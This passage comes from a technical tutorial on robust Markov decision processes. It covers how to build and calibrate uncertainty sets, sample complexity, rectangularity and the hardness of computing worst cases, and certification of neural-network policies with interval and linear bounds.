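For a Wasserstein ball over finitely many states, the worst case is a linear program in the amounts m(s, s′).

### Letting data set the radius

The radius of 0.2 for the bridges was an assumption, but trial crossings can supply one. If the robot makes n independent trials on a bridge and succeeds in a fraction p̂ of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is far from the true probability p:

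Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

The set has to be right about both bridges at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate is off by e or more is at most the sum of the two separate chances, 4 exp(−2ne²). For 95% joint confidence this sum must be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln(80) / (2e²)

A radius of 0.2 therefore takes 55 trials per bridge and a radius of 0.1 takes 220, because halving the radius quadruples the number of trials needed.

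Suppose both observed frequencies are close to 0.9. After 55 trials per bridge, crossing guarantees 4.9, so the robot should take the detour. After 220, crossing guarantees 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4, so it should cross. The decision changes at a radius just over 0.125, or 140 trials per bridge. The designer has to fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

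Only an overestimate of the success probability can hurt the robot, so a one-sided version of the inequality is enough, and it reduces the 220 trials to 185. The number of trials needed per parameter grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. For a thousand crossings instead of two, the two-sided calculation gives 530 trials per crossing.

A designer with no data can instead calculate the largest radius at which a decision still meets its requirement, known in robust optimisation as the radius of stability. If the requirement is to earn at least 6, crossing the bridges meets it up to a radius of 0.125, and the designer can then consider whether an error of that size is plausible.

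### Why coverage is enough

The step from "the set probably contains the true model" to "the promised return probably holds" takes only a few lines. Let P* be the true model, U the set built from the data, and π the policy that the designer chooses with the help of the same data. The promised return L is the worst-case return of π over U, so R(π, P*) ≥ L whenever P* is in U, and therefore

Pr(R(π, P*) ≥ L) ≥ Pr(P* is in U) ≥ 0.95

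The argument doesn't depend on how the designer picked π. This helps because a designer who compares many policies on one dataset tends to pick one that happens to look better on that dataset than it is. With coverage, the guarantee holds for all policies at once, including the one that looks best after the comparison.

The 95% describes the procedure: if many designers each ran their own 220 trials per bridge, on average at least 95% of them would end up with a set that contains the true values. The guarantee applies to the expected return, since any single trip across the bridges earns either 10 or nothing. It also requires that the trials be run on the same bridges the robot will later cross, in the same condition. A set built from last summer's data, however much there is, may not cover the bridges' condition this winter.

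Coverage is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. In the van example, suppose each parcel's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2 kg. The sum of the zᵢ² is then around 33, far above the 9 that the ellipsoid with Ω = 3 allows, so the true errors almost never lie inside the set. The chance of overloading is still at most 1.1%. A small set can be enough here because the agent chooses its load without seeing the errors and only their total matters. If it chose the load after looking at noisy weighings of the same parcels, it would tend to pick parcels that were heavier than their readings, and the bound would no longer apply.

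The designer can also use the scenario approach, which doesn't require choosing a shape. It treats each past observation as one member of the set and finds the best solution that works for all of them. If a drone's battery reserve covers the most demanding of 59 independent past flights, then with 95% confidence it will be enough for at least 95% of future flights. A convex problem with ten decision variables needs 311 observations for the same assurance. This is a weaker kind of guarantee, because the reserve may be too small for up to 5% of flights, and there is no limit on how badly those flights could go.

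### How much data a robust policy needs

The bridges' radius represents missing data, so it shrinks as trials accumulate. A radius can also represent a lasting difference, such as the gap between a simulator and a real street, which more simulation won't remove. We then use the data to locate the centre of the set. The sample complexity is the number of samples an algorithm needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible.

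Shi and colleagues studied this for a simulator that the designer can query from any state and action. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies, puts a ball of fixed radius σ around each estimate and solves the resulting robust MDP. For an ordinary MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the requirement is known to be about SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²), leaving out constants and logarithms. For a total-variation ball, Shi and colleagues prove that it is about

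SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × min(1/(1 − γ), 1/σ)

The robust problem never needs more samples than the ordinary one. The two need the same number up to a radius σ of about 1 − γ, and beyond that the robust problem needs fewer by a factor of σ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the factor is 20.

Robustness makes the learning easier here because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at every step, whatever the agent does, so being in a good state is only a temporary advantage. With these values, the worst-case returns from the best and worst states can differ by at most 4.8, compared with 100 in an ordinary MDP, so the agent needs less data to estimate them. This reduction comes from choosing a less ambitious target, and a designer shouldn't assume it has no downside.

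With a chi-square ball of radius about 1, by contrast, the robust problem needs 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as the ordinary one, or 100 times as much in the example. This is probably because the adversary can make rare events much more likely. If an accident has a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000, the adversary can raise it to about 1 in 100. The worst case then depends heavily on an event that may not appear once in thousands of samples. Under total variation, the adversary can raise the accident's probability by σ whether its nominal probability is 1 in 10,000 or zero, so the exact nominal probability hardly matters.

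KL balls were harder to analyse. Early upper bounds grew exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and later ones depended on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, p_min. Wang and colleagues narrowed the remaining gap:

| Radius δ of the KL ball | Data needed, compared with the ordinary problem |
|---|---|
| Below both (1 − γ)² and p_min | The same order |
| Around 1, if that is below log(1/p_min) | More, by a factor of at least about 1/(1 − γ) |
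| log(1/p_min) or more | About SA/p_min samples, whatever the accuracy ε |

At the radius in the last row, the adversary can make any possible next state certain, so the algorithm only has to identify which next states are possible, and it takes about 1/p_min samples to see the rarest one. For a bridge with a nominal failure probability of 0.1, this happens at δ = 2.3, where the robust model allows the crossing to fail every time. For radii between the extremes, the upper and lower bounds of Wang and colleagues still differ by a factor of up to the larger of 1/(1 − γ) and (1 − γ)/p_min.

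Few designers have a simulator they can start from any state. Shi and colleagues extend their upper bounds to logged data by replacing SA with 1/μ, where μ is the share of the log made up by the rarest state–action pair. If that pair makes up a millionth of the log, the bound is as large as for a problem with a million state–action pairs.

### Learning the set from examples

For some hazards there is no obvious formula. Fog changes an image in a way that people recognise at once, but the foggy image isn't within a small distance of the clear one, pixel by pixel. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the set from pairs of images, one clean (x) and one perturbed (x̃). They train a generator g that takes the clean image and a short list of numbers z, and produces a perturbed version. The learned set contains everything the generator can produce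 from a ball of such lists:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Because g contains the complicated part, the designer only has to specify an ordinary ball and its radius. The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the difference between x and x̃ into z and to rebuild x̃ from x and z.

Wong and Kolter want a learned set to have two properties. The necessary subset property is that, for each observed pair, the set contains an image close to x̃. Sufficient likelihood is that a random draw of z gives the observed x̃ a high enough probability. A set used by an adversary needs the first property, and the second makes the set useful for generating extra training images. Wong and Kolter prove that a generator that does well on its training objective has both properties, but they note that real networks may not reach the limit in which the approximation error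 vanishes.

The set of all possible images satisfies the first property, because it contains every perturbed image exactly, but it is useless for a guarantee for the same reason that an unrestricted adversary is. The second property discourages sets this broad, because a generator that spreads its probability too widely assigns little of it to the observed images.

In their main experiment, Wong and Kolter learned a set from twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption of small photographs. They took the radii from the data: 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded perturbations. They then attacked several image classifiers within the learned set and recorded the percentage of test images that each still got right:

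| Training method | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Adding the corrupted photographs | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Adding random samples from the learned set | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Training against attacks within the learned set | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

At the two smaller radii, random samples account for most of the improvement, and training against attacks is clearly better only at the largest. The adversarially trained classifier was slightly less accurate on clean images, at 94.6% compared with 95.2% for the ordinary one. The comparison favours the last two methods, since the attacks come from the same generator that supplied their training images.

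A second experiment used a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the task was to label the materials in each scene. Training against the learned set, rather than directly on the photographs, raised accuracy under the strongest attacks from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy under ordinary changes of lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

A certificate for a learned set covers only what the generator can produce. Real fog that the generator reproduces only approximately is outside the set. A quarter of the encoded perturbations also lie beyond the largest radius in the table.

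### When only the family of sets is known

A designer may know the general form of the perturbations but not their size. For example, they may know that glare shifts pixel values, but not by how much. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) study when a classifier can still learn to be robust. They assume that the true perturbation type, a rule that assigns a set of allowed changes to each input, belongs to a known family.

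The easiest families of perturbation types are ordered, like balls of increasing radius, so a classifier that withstands a larger type also withstands every smaller one. If one of the candidate classifiers makes no errors under the true type, the learner can look for the largest type under which some candidate still fits the training sample perfectly. That type is at least as large as the true one, because some candidate fits the sample perfectly under the true type. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning is possible in this setting whenever the set of candidates has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility.

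Without a perfect classifier, examples alone aren't enough, even if the family is ordered. Suppose a camera produces only two images, a clear road (60% of the time) and a road with a faint obstacle (40%), and the designer doesn't know whether glare can make one look like the other. If it can't, the best classifier tells them apart and is always right. If it can, that classifier is vulnerable on every image, and the best choice is to always answer "clear", which is wrong 40% of the time. Unperturbed examples look the same in both cases, so more of them won't help.

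One of the two remedies Lechner and colleagues consider is a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that takes a classifier and an input and either returns an allowed change that alters the classifier's answer or confirms that none exists. With such an oracle, finite VC dimension is again enough for ordered families and for combinations of finitely many of them, even without a perfect classifier. Real attacks aren't perfect oracles because they can't confirm that no such change exists.

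The other remedy is to let the classifier abstain and to penalize abstaining only on clean inputs. If a perfect classifier exists for the true type, examples are then sufficient for combinations of finitely many ordered families, without any oracle. For an agent, abstaining has to be an action, such as stopping or handing over to a person. A delivery robot can usually stop when its camera image looks doubtful, but a drone over a pond must first reach a place where it can land.

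## Computing the worst case in a robust MDP

A perturbation set usually contains infinitely many environments, so a designer can't find the worst one by trying them all. Rectangular sets make the search easier because it splits into a small problem at each state, and a simple repeated calculation combines the answers. Most other sets can't be split this way, and even finding out how badly one fixed policy can do may take too long to be practical.

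### Two kinds of rectangular set

U_s is the set of transition probabilities that the perturbation set allows out of state s, for all actions together, and U_sa is the set it allows after action a in state s. A perturbation set is state-rectangular if it contains every combination of one choice from each U_s, and state-action-rectangular if it contains every combination of one choice from each U_sa. The second condition is stricter because it also requires the changes to different actions in the same state to be independent.

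One can test the first condition by taking any two environments in the set and building a third that uses the first one's transitions in some states and the second one's in the rest. If the set is state-rectangular, the third environment always belongs to it. The box of bridge probabilities passes this test, and it also meets the stricter condition because the robot has only one uncertain action at each bridge. The machine with two levers and two possible wirings is state-rectangular but not state-action-rectangular, because a wiring that connects the left lever to the reward always connects the right one to the empty room. If the designer treated the levers as independent, the set would gain a machine in which both levers lead to the empty room, and the guarantee would fall from 2.37 to 0.

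### The robust Bellman equation

Standard algorithms easily find the best policy π for given transition probabilities P, but finding the worst P for a given policy can be very hard, even though the return R(π, P) depends on both in much the same way. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the sets from which the agent and the adversary choose. The agent can pick any action in one state without restricting its choice in another. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose transition probabilities independently in each state too, so finding the worst case for a fixed policy becomes an ordinary MDP. In this MDP, the adversary's actions in state s are the members of U_s, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

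Let v(s) be the highest return that the agent can guarantee when it starts in state s. For a state-action-rectangular set, these values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U_sa of Σ p(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ]

To derive the equation for v, we split the return into the first reward and everything after it. Once the agent reaches s′, the most it can guarantee is v(s′). Because the set is rectangular, the adversary's choice of p in state s doesn't limit its choices in s′, so the most harmful p is the one that minimises the first reward plus the discounted guarantee from the next state. If the agent later returns to s, the adversary faces the same minimisation and has no reason to choose differently. The agent therefore picks the action whose minimum is highest. Without rectangularity, choosing the worst p in s might rule out the worst transitions in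 s′.

For a state-rectangular set, the agent chooses a probability π(a) for each action, and the adversary chooses one member of U_s, which fixes the distribution p_a for every action a:

v(s) = max over π of [ min over p in U_s of Σ_a π(a) Σ p_a(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ]

Here the agent may need to randomise, as it does at the levers. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1 in which the best probability is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. This number is irrational, so a program that works with fractions can only approximate it.

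If a state-rectangular set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, some stationary policy is optimal and memory gives no advantage. The two wirings alone aren't a convex set, which is why an agent with memory could guarantee 4.29 there. Adding their mixtures includes a machine where each lever leads to the reward half the time. Every policy earns 2.37 on that machine, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.37, even with memory. Every convex state-rectangular set that includes its boundary has an environment where no policy can earn more than the best guarantee. State-action-rectangular sets have one even if they aren't convex, and some optimal policy for them needs no randomisation.

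### Robust value iteration

The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so we can't simply read them off. Instead, treat the right-hand side as an operation T that takes a list of values v and returns a new list Tv. This operation is a contraction, which means that it brings any two lists v and w closer together:

max over s of |Tv(s) − Tw(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |v(s) − w(s)|

To see why, let d be the largest difference between the two lists. For a fixed action and a fixed p, replacing v with w changes the expected total by at most γd, because the probabilities in p add up to 1. If no number in a collection changes by more than γd, neither does the smallest or the largest of them. Taking the minimum over p and the maximum over actions therefore preserves the bound. It follows that exactly one list satisfies v = Tv, and that applying T repeatedly approaches it from any starting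 point. This is robust value iteration:

1. Give every state a starting value, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the p in U_sa that gives the lowest expected total under the current values.
3. Set each state's new value to the largest of these totals over the actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ).
5. In each state, choose the action with the largest total.

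The values are then within ε of the correct ones, and the policy's worst-case return is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the method needs at most 70 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 922 at 0.99.

If the iteration starts from the lowest possible value, r_min/(1 − γ), the values can only rise, and in every round they are lower bounds on what the policy derived from them guarantees. A designer who stops early therefore still has a valid certificate, though a looser one than more rounds would give.

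For the two bridges, suppose the radius is 0.1, so that each crossing succeeds with probability at least 0.8. All values start at 0. In the first round, the value at the second bridge becomes 0.8 × 10 = 8. Crossing from the depot is still worth 0 because it leads to a state whose old value was 0, so the depot takes its value of 6 from the detour. In the second round, crossing from the depot is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than the detour. This matches the direct calculation for that radius. At a radius of 0.2, the same two rounds give a value of 4.9 for crossing, so the detour is better. The contraction argument doesn't apply here because the example has no discounting, but two rounds give the exact answer because the trip has at most two uncertain moves.

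### Finding the worst distribution

Almost all the work in value iteration is in step 2, which has to find a worst distribution for every state and action in every round. How long this takes depends on the shape of the set. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. Suppose an action leads to three possible next states, with values of 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal average is

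0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.2

An L1 ball of radius 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability, because the L1 distance counts the moved probability twice, once at the state it leaves and once at the state it reaches. Moving it from a state worth x to a state worth y lowers the average by 0.1 × (x − y), so the adversary does the most damage by moving it from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average falls to 7.2. With a radius above 1.4, the adversary would move all the probability out of the best state and then take some from the second best.

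The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single probability, so an L∞ ball can allow many changes at once. If four next states are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, each with probability 0.25, the nominal average is 5. The worst case in an L1 ball of radius 0.2 is 4. In an L∞ ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can take 0.1 from the probability of each of the two better states and give 0.1 to each of the two worse ones, which lowers the average to 3.4.

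A short procedure solves the L∞ problem exactly. It sorts the next states by value and puts one marker on the best state and another on the worst. It then moves probability from the first marked state to the second until one of them reaches its limit, shifts that marker inwards by one state, and continues until the markers meet. For n next states, this takes time proportional to n log n, because sorting is the slowest part. A general linear-programming solver also works, but its running time grows roughly as n^3.5 and depends on the number of digits in the inputs.

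State-rectangular sets require more computation at each state, because the best mixture of actions and the worst distributions depend on each other. The problem at each state is still small and convex, so standard methods can solve it. All these methods keep a separate value for every state, which is impossible for an agent that sees camera images and acts through a neural network.

### How fast an exact answer is possible

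Policy iteration can finish with an exact answer, while value iteration may only approach the right values. Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its worst-case return from every state, and then switches each state to the action with the best worst-case total. It repeats these steps until no state switches. Each round takes more computation than a round of value iteration because evaluating the policy means solving the adversary's MDP.

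Policy iteration is strongly polynomial if, roughly, the number of arithmetic operations grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have. In 2011 Yinyu Ye gave the first algorithm with this property for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. Whether policy iteration has it for robust MDPs remained open until January 2026, when Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* that it does for state-action-rectangular L∞ sets at a fixed discount factor.

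An earlier paper claimed, without proof, that a polynomial bound for L∞ sets followed from a known result about two-player games. The January paper points out that translating the problem into a game requires one action for every corner of the perturbation set, and an L∞ ball can have exponentially many corners. With 20 equally likely next states and a small radius, the adversary reaches a corner by raising any ten probabilities and lowering the other ten, so the set for a single action has 184,756 corners. The January paper's proof instead tracks how much probability the adversary still has to move before its choice is optimal. One step relies on a combinatorial theorem, and an AI mathematics agent from Google DeepMind independently found a stronger version of that theorem shortly afterwards.

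*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, May 2026) extended the result to L1 sets and separated the agent's part of the problem from the adversary's. With n states, m actions and a fixed discount factor, the agent's policy changes at most on the order of nm times, whatever the shape of the state-action-rectangular set. Evaluating each policy against the adversary takes on the order of n³ log² n rounds for L1 and L∞ sets, which improves the January bound for L∞ by a factor of n.

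Other norms behave differently. The Lp distance raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance. In the example with next-state values of 10, 6 and 0, an L2 ball of radius 0.1 has a worst-case average of 8.2 − 0.1 × √(152/3), or about 7.49. Such roots accumulate from state to state. For p = 2, the May paper shows that deciding whether a worst-case value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. The square-root problem is difficult because two such sums can be extremely close, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for it since it was posed in 1976. Asadi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every whole number p above 1. They also prove that the threshold problem is no harder than deciding whether a system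 of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

These results concern exact values, so a designer who can accept a small error can use value iteration with any of these norms. The restriction to a fixed discount factor matters more in practice, because the bound on the number of policy changes contains the factor log(1 − γ)/log γ, which rises from about 22 at γ = 0.9 to 458 at γ = 0.99 and 6,900 at γ = 0.999.

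### When one hazard affects several states

A delivery robot must cross the same river twice, first by ferry and then at a ford. High water helps the ferry and makes the ford dangerous. Let t be the water level on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the ferry crossing succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.2t and the ford crossing with probability 0.9 − 0.2t. Delivery earns 10 and the detour again earns 6.

The set isn't rectangular, because one number determines the transitions in two states. The river can't be high and low on the same trip, so the true worst case for crossing is 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 6.3, which occurs at either extreme, and the robot should cross. The robust Bellman equation minimizes over each state separately, which combines low water at the ferry with high water at the ford. It therefore values the crossing at only 10 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9, and a robot using that value would take the detour.

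The calculation still converges here because T is a contraction for any set, but it computes the worst-case value for the smallest rectangular set that contains the actual set. That value is a valid lower bound, and the amount of performance lost by using it varies from problem to problem.

With a non-rectangular set, the agent may also have no single policy that is best from every starting point. If the robot might start at either crossing, the adversary's choice of water level depends on where the robot is more likely to start, and the best policy can depend on this too. Grand-Clément shows that, among convex sets that include their boundary, only state-rectangular sets guarantee that, whatever the rewards and discount factor, some policy is best from every starting distribution.

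### Why even checking one policy can be intractable

There is almost certainly no fast way to compute the true worst case for general sets, which makes the rectangular bound more important. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem. This problem asks whether a traveller can follow the one-way roads on a map to visit every town exactly once and return to the start.

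The proof turns a map with N towns into a robust MDP as follows:

1. Each town is a state. The agent has only one action, so there is no policy to choose, and it starts in its home town.
2. The agent earns 1 whenever it is at home and 0 elsewhere. The adversary therefore wants to keep it away from home for as long as possible.
3. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities. It can use only the roads on the map, and the probabilities of all the roads into each town must add up to 1, like those of the roads out of it.

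The rule about incoming roads prevents the adversary from trapping the agent away from home. It makes the agent spend equal time, in the long run, in every town it keeps visiting. The average time between visits home is therefore at most N steps. Because of discounting, irregularly spaced visits home give a higher expected return than regular ones with the same average spacing, so the agent's discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γ^N). It equals this minimum only if the agent comes home after exactly N steps every time, which requires a tour of all the towns. Computing the worst-case return would therefore also determine whether the map has such a tour.

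With four towns and γ = 0.9, a full tour gives a return of 2.91. If the roads allow only two separate loops of two towns each, the agent is home every second step and the return is 5.26.

The set in this proof is convex and defined by simple linear constraints, so the difficulty comes only from the rule that links the towns' probabilities. Without that rule, the set would be rectangular, and robust value iteration would quickly find the worst case. For example, if the map had a road from home to a pair of towns connected in both directions, the adversary would send the agent to those towns and keep it there, for a return of 1.

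### Why dynamic programming needs rectangular sets

Dynamic programming solves a long decision problem through the Bellman equation, which links each state's value to the values of the next states. Researchers have looked for sets that are less cautious than rectangular ones but still allow dynamic programming. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the Bellman equation gives the right worst-case return for every possible reward function only if the set is rectangular.

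Their proof relies on a condition they call the simultaneous solvability property. At each state, the Bellman equation uses the transitions that minimise that state's own total. For the result to be correct, a single member of the set must achieve all these minima at once. The river example lacks this property because the ferry's total is lowest at low water and the ford's at high water.

The argument is clearest when γ = 0, so that only the first reward counts. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any state. With the Bellman equation, we minimize over environments separately for each state and then average the results, while the true worst case is the lowest average in any single environment. The two agree only if one environment is worst for every state. If the set isn't rectangular, we can choose rewards for which no environment is.

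The result strictly concerns the set together with all mixtures of its members. For example, if two states each have one uncertain probability, the set could consist of the four corners of a square and its centre. This set isn't rectangular, because it contains the centre but not the midpoints of the sides. The Bellman equation still gives the right worst case for a fixed stationary policy, because some corner is always at least as bad as the centre. The result also concerns all reward functions together, so for a particular reward function, the equation may give the right worst case even when the set is not rectangular.

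### Sets built from shared factors

Factor sets, which the technical literature calls r-rectangular, were a promising way to represent hazards that affect many states. A designer might describe a robot's movements as a blend of two patterns, one for dry ground and one for wet, with known weights that depend on where the robot is and what it does. Each pattern, or factor, is a probability distribution wᵢ over next states, and only the factors are uncertain:

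P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′)

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are fixed, and each factor can vary independently within its own set Wᵢ. A change in the wet pattern changes the robot's movements everywhere at once, so the set generally isn't rectangular. Goh and coauthors introduced such sets in work that compared the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

The original papers showed that factor sets are tractable if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The reason is easy to see if we divide each move into two halves. In the first half, the environment picks a factor using the known weights. In the second half, that factor picks the next state. If we treat each factor as an extra state, all the uncertainty sits in these extra states, where the factors vary independently, so the enlarged problem is rectangular. (Each original step now takes two moves,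 so the discount factor becomes √γ.)

This also limits what factor sets can achieve. The adversary does the most harm when each factor leads to low-valued next states, so the same factors are worst in every state. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that evaluating a policy on a factor set gives the same result as evaluating it on the smallest rectangular set that contains the factor set. Choosing the factor set over that rectangular set therefore does not make the guarantee less cautious.

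Evaluating a policy in a robust MDP becomes NP-hard, even with a single factor, if the reward also depends on the next state. Grand-Clément proves this in his notes of November 2026 and credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof. In an ordinary MDP, this dependence makes no difference because we can replace the reward with its average over the next states, but in a robust MDP that average changes with the transition probabilities.

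That proof uses the clique problem, which asks for the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. The states are the people, and at each step the environment draws the next person from the same distribution w, regardless of who the current person is. The agent earns 0 if two people drawn in succession know each other, and 1 if they don't or if they are the same person. The adversary minimizes the reward by spreading w evenly over the largest group of mutual acquaintances, because a larger group makes it less likely that the same person is drawn twice in a row. With γ = 1/2, the worst-case return is 1/k, where k is the size of that group. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to find k, and finding k is also NP-hard.

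Rewards that depend on the next state arise in everyday tasks. A delivery robot, for example, might earn 10 if it arrives and nothing if it falls into the river. In an ordinary MDP, the designer could move the reward to the following step and attach it to the state where the robot ends up. In the clique problem, this requires each state to also record the previous person, and the transitions are then no longer blends of a fixed list of independent factors.

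### Methods for non-rectangular sets

A policy-gradient method improves a policy by many small changes to its action probabilities, each in the direction that raises the return. A robust version finds the worst environment for the current policy, makes a small change that raises the return there, and repeats. This doesn't need a Bellman equation for the best policy, which seems useful for non-rectangular sets, but finding the worst environment is still NP-hard for a general set. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that recent methods of this type use this step, called policy evaluation, as a subroutine. If a method replaces it with a local search, which may miss the worst environment, the result is an attack and not a certificate.

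Even if we can compute each policy's worst-case return exactly, improving a policy in small steps can end at one that isn't optimal. For a convex state-rectangular set, Grand-Clément shows that if a stationary policy isn't optimal from every starting state, some change to what it does in a single state raises its worst-case return from at least one state and lowers it from none. This can fail without rectangularity, as a small example shows. A maintenance robot passes two valves on the same pipe and decides at each whether to turn it. If the pipe is blocked, turning either valve earns 1 and ends the job, and turning neither earns 0. If the pipe is clear, the robot passes both valves and earns 1, minus 1 if it turned the first and minus 0.8 if it turned the second. The set contains only these two cases, so it isn't rectangular, because the pipe can't be blocked at one valve and clear at the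 other.

Let x and y be the probabilities that a robot without memory turns the first and second valves. Its return is x + y − xy if the pipe is blocked and 1 − x − 0.8y if it is clear. At x = 0.5 and y = 0, both returns are 0.5, and any small change in x or y lowers at least one of them, so a gradient method that reaches this point stays there. Leaving the first valve alone and turning the second with probability 5/9 guarantees a higher return, about 0.56. To find that policy, the method has to start somewhere else or make a large jump.

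If only a few numbers link the states, a designer can divide the set into pieces and apply the rectangular bound to each. The worst case over the whole set is the worst of the pieces' worst cases, and the bound is tighter on a small piece because the values of the linked quantities can't be as inconsistent with each other. For the river, treating the whole range of water levels as one piece gives the crossing a guarantee of 4.9. Two equal pieces raise this to 5.6, four to 5.95 and eight to 6.125. Eight pieces are enough to prove that crossing beats the detour, without computing the exact worst case of 6.3.

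The computation this method requires grows quickly with the number of linked quantities. Eight pieces are enough for one water level, but ten independent quantities, each divided into eight, give more than a billion pieces.

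## Certifying a neural-network policy

Robust value iteration can't produce a policy for a drone that steers by camera, so the designer usually trains a neural network by other means. The designer then has to prove that the agent behaves acceptably for every observation in a stated set, such as all images within some distance of the one the camera recorded.

A certificate may cover a single action or a whole episode. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, its network typically scores each one, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Showing that this action outscores every other action at every point in the perturbation set is enough to certify the choice. A certificate for an episode is a lower bound on the return when the observations may be wrong at every step. Most verification tools analyze a single pass through the network, and certificates for episodes build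 on these tools.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each unit in a neural network sums the previous layer's outputs with learned weights to get z. In a common design, it then outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive (the unit is active) and 0 otherwise (the unit is inactive). If we knew which units were active, the network would be a linear function of its input, and a linear program could find the lowest score difference over a box of observations. But a unit may be active for some observations in the box and inactive for others. Each undecided unit splits the problem into two cases, so k of them can lead to 2^k linear programs. The networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have 300 units each. If all 300 were undecided, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

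Guy Katz and coauthors proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one or showing that none exists is hard. To see why, we can encode 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. When every input is exactly 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values in between, we add an output x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. All these outputs can be zero together only if the formula has a solution. A fast exact verifier for every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

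In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 100 test problems built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four of the thirteen tools in the competition answered all 100 correctly, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the fastest way to get a certificate. It replaces each number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it, and computes the ranges layer by layer. This takes about as long as running the network twice.

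The ranges are often too wide, as a network with two units shows:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 2. But the sum is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The bound is too high because the interval calculation combines the first unit's highest output, which needs x = 1, with the second's, which needs x = −1.

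Splitting the input range at zero removes the error. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is inactive and the sum is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is inactive and the sum is again at most 1. The split requires two calculations instead of one.

### Linear bounds

Another way to remove the error is to remember how each unit's output depends on x. Suppose the input z of an undecided unit lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above. Then two parallel lines enclose its output:

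z × u/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z − l) × u/(u − l)

This is a relaxation because it allows outputs between the lines that the unit can't produce. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels and the upper bound is 1, which is exact and requires no splitting.

Linear bounds aren't always exact. Suppose a drone's network turns a sensor reading x between −1 and 1 into a sideways thrust

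f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

and the thrust must never exceed 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Intervals give an upper bound of 1. For linear bounds, we use the upper line for the first unit and, because the second is subtracted, its lower line. The second unit's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so its lower line has slope 1/4, and

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2 × (x − 0.5)/4 = 0.75

This improves on intervals but still doesn't prove that the thrust stays below 0.6. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound, and the stronger tools search for the best slopes by gradient ascent. Here 1/4 is already the best slope, so the search wouldn't help.

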